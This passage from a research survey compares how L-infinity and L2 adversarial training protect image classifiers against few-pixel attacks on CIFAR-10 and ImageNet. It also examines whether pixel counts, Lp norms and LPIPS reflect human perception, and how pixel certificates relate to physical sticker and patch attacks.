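Newer measurements on CIFAR-10 show that L-infinity training protects against few-pixel attacks more than Kotyan and Vargas found. In the five-pixel tests of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, sparse-AutoAttack left 5.7% of the images unbroken on an ordinary PreAct ResNet-18 and 44.3% on Gowal and colleagues' L-infinity-trained network of the same type. Kotyan and Vargas's search probably understated the difference because it missed many attacks on ordinary networks.

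The benefit largely disappears at 20 pixels. The combined attacks fail on 2.6% to 7.4% of the images for five networks trained against L-infinity changes, and on 3.9% to 11.1% for four trained against L2 changes. Both groups are much less robust to these attacks than the two networks trained against few-pixel changes.

L2 training may transfer better than L-infinity training to attacks that limit the number of pixels, because it permits larger changes to single pixels, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained the same type of network in both norms. When the attacker may change 20 pixels, the L2 version withstands the attack on 6.2% of the images and the L-infinity version on 2.6%. For a similar pair by Sehwag and colleagues, the figures are 3.9% for L2 and 4.2% for L-infinity, a difference well within sampling error.

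On ImageNet, L-infinity training helps much less. When the combined attacks may change 20 pixels, an ordinary ResNet-50 still classifies 15.0% of all photographs correctly, and two trained against L-infinity changes classify 16.9% and 14.8% correctly. At 100 pixels, the figures are 0.3% for the ordinary network and 2.3% and 2.9% for the other two. L-infinity training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, so the gain among photographs classified correctly before the attack is probably somewhat larger.

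The CIFAR-10 results fit two earlier conclusions that seem to conflict. *Adversarial examples and where to find them* reports that L-infinity training improves robustness in other norms surprisingly well. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that any single, simple type of change is probably insufficient, and notes that networks made robust to L-infinity changes remain vulnerable to small rotations. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training can greatly raise robust accuracy at five pixels and still leave a network with almost none at 20, so one cannot infer robust accuracy at either pixel count from an L-infinity score alone.

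A network trained against several norms at once still needs to be tested against each one. One network for classifying digits, trained with gradient-based attacks in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy dropped to 52% under attacks that don't use gradients. The training had made the gradients misleading for L1 and L2 attacks without making the network robust to them.

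### Pixel counts and human perception

Ruan and colleagues write that the pixel count is "good at approximating human visual perception". They cite a study by Papernot and colleagues of 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. By their account, nearly all participants recognised images with fewer than 5.61% of the pixels changed, and 90% recognised images with fewer than 14.29% changed. They convert these thresholds to 44 and 112 pixels on MNIST, and to 57 and 146 pixels on CIFAR-10.

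The study does not support all of this. Papernot and colleagues used only handwritten digits, and they asked whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. The CIFAR-10 figures therefore apply percentages from digits to colour photographs.

| Images shown | Correctly named |
|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed | 71% |

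The percentages are shares of the images, not the participants. In their account of the study, Papernot and colleagues mention the 14.29% threshold but none at 5.61%.

Another part of the same study varied how strongly the pixels changed. People named the altered digits about as accurately as unaltered ones when the changes were at most 0.7, but only about 90% correctly when the changes were 1. The size of a change evidently matters to people, which weakens the case for using the pixel count as a measure of perception, because the pixel count does not measure size.

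The study concerns how many pixels can change while a digit stays readable. Participants did not judge whether two images looked alike, and someone may easily read a 7 covered with a hundred white specks while noticing at once that the picture has been altered. Readability is relevant to a pixel budget because a new label is clearly an error only if people would still give the old one. A few extra pixels can close the top of a handwritten 4 and make it a 9, in which case a classifier should change its label.

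Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, object to all Lp norms as measures of perceived similarity. The objection, as stated in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), is that closeness in such a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which people barely notice but which can produce a large distance. Removing a few important edges can produce a small distance even though people notice the change. For pixel counts, a simpler example is brightening a whole photograph by 1/255, which changes nearly every pixel but makes no visible difference.

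Experiments support the objection. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) measured how much an image must change before people notice, and compared these thresholds with several distances. None matched well. The L3 norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes, came closest, but even its value varied considerably between changes that people could only just notice. The L3 size of one pixel turned from black to white is 1.44, against 0.46 for a shift of 8/255 across a CIFAR-10 image. By this measure the single-pixel change is about three times as noticeable, although the two changes are nearly equal in the L2 norm.

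*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measures distance with LPIPS, which passes both images through a neural network and compares the outputs of its internal layers. Earlier work had found that such comparisons correlate well with human judgements of similarity, and LPIPS weights them according to a collection of those judgements. But a guarantee within an LPIPS distance is harder to interpret than one within a pixel count, which anyone can check, because the LPIPS distance depends on a second network.

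### Attackers, stickers and patches

Ruan and colleagues also argue that pixel counts suit attackers who can only submit images and see the resulting labels, because changing several pixels is arguably easier than changing nearly all of them. But for someone editing an image file, changing every pixel is no harder than changing one. Attackers who see only labels also aren't limited to changing a few pixels, since Kotyan and Vargas's L-infinity attack works without access to the network's gradients.

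The argument is stronger for physical objects. In the IJCAI version, Ruan and colleagues hypothesise, but do not test, that the pixel count is a good proxy for attacks that modify a small part of an object, such as by putting a sticker on a street sign, and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

A sticker that covers at most k pixels is one of the changes that a budget of k pixels allows, so a safe radius of k also protects against such stickers. But the budget allows many other changes. A 28 by 28 image has about 3 × 10²⁰ sets of nine pixels, and only 676 of them form a 3 by 3 block. A verifier for 3 by 3 stickers needs to check only those 676 blocks. As with CertMask's patches, passing all these checks guarantees a safe radius of only 1.

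Real stickers are also large compared with the pixel budgets used in proofs. A square sticker 10 centimetres wide on a sign 60 centimetres wide covers about 28 pixels when the sign is 32 pixels wide in the image, and about 278 when the car is closer and the sign is 100 pixels wide. Both counts exceed the six pixels that FocusBranch's proofs can handle and the median certificate of 16 pixels obtained on ImageNet by hiding pixels.

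Attacks on scattered pixels often missed successful patches in Zhong and Liu's experiments, so they are not a reliable substitute for a sticker test. Attacking with patches directly is a better way to test robustness to stickers.

Another difficulty is that the rest of the image also changes in a physical attack. Two photographs of the same sign differ slightly at almost every pixel because of camera noise and changing light. A pixel certificate for one photograph therefore guarantees little about the next, whether or not the sign has a sticker on it.

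A more realistic budget would let k pixels change arbitrarily and all others by at most ε. Linear relaxation could handle this with a small adjustment. For each pixel, let D be the most that an arbitrary change can lower a linear function, and E the most that a change of at most ε can lower it. The worst attack then lowers the function by the sum of E over all pixels plus the sum of the k largest values of D − E. Even this budget would not cover a new viewing angle, which moves the edges of the sign and can change many pixels by much more than ε.
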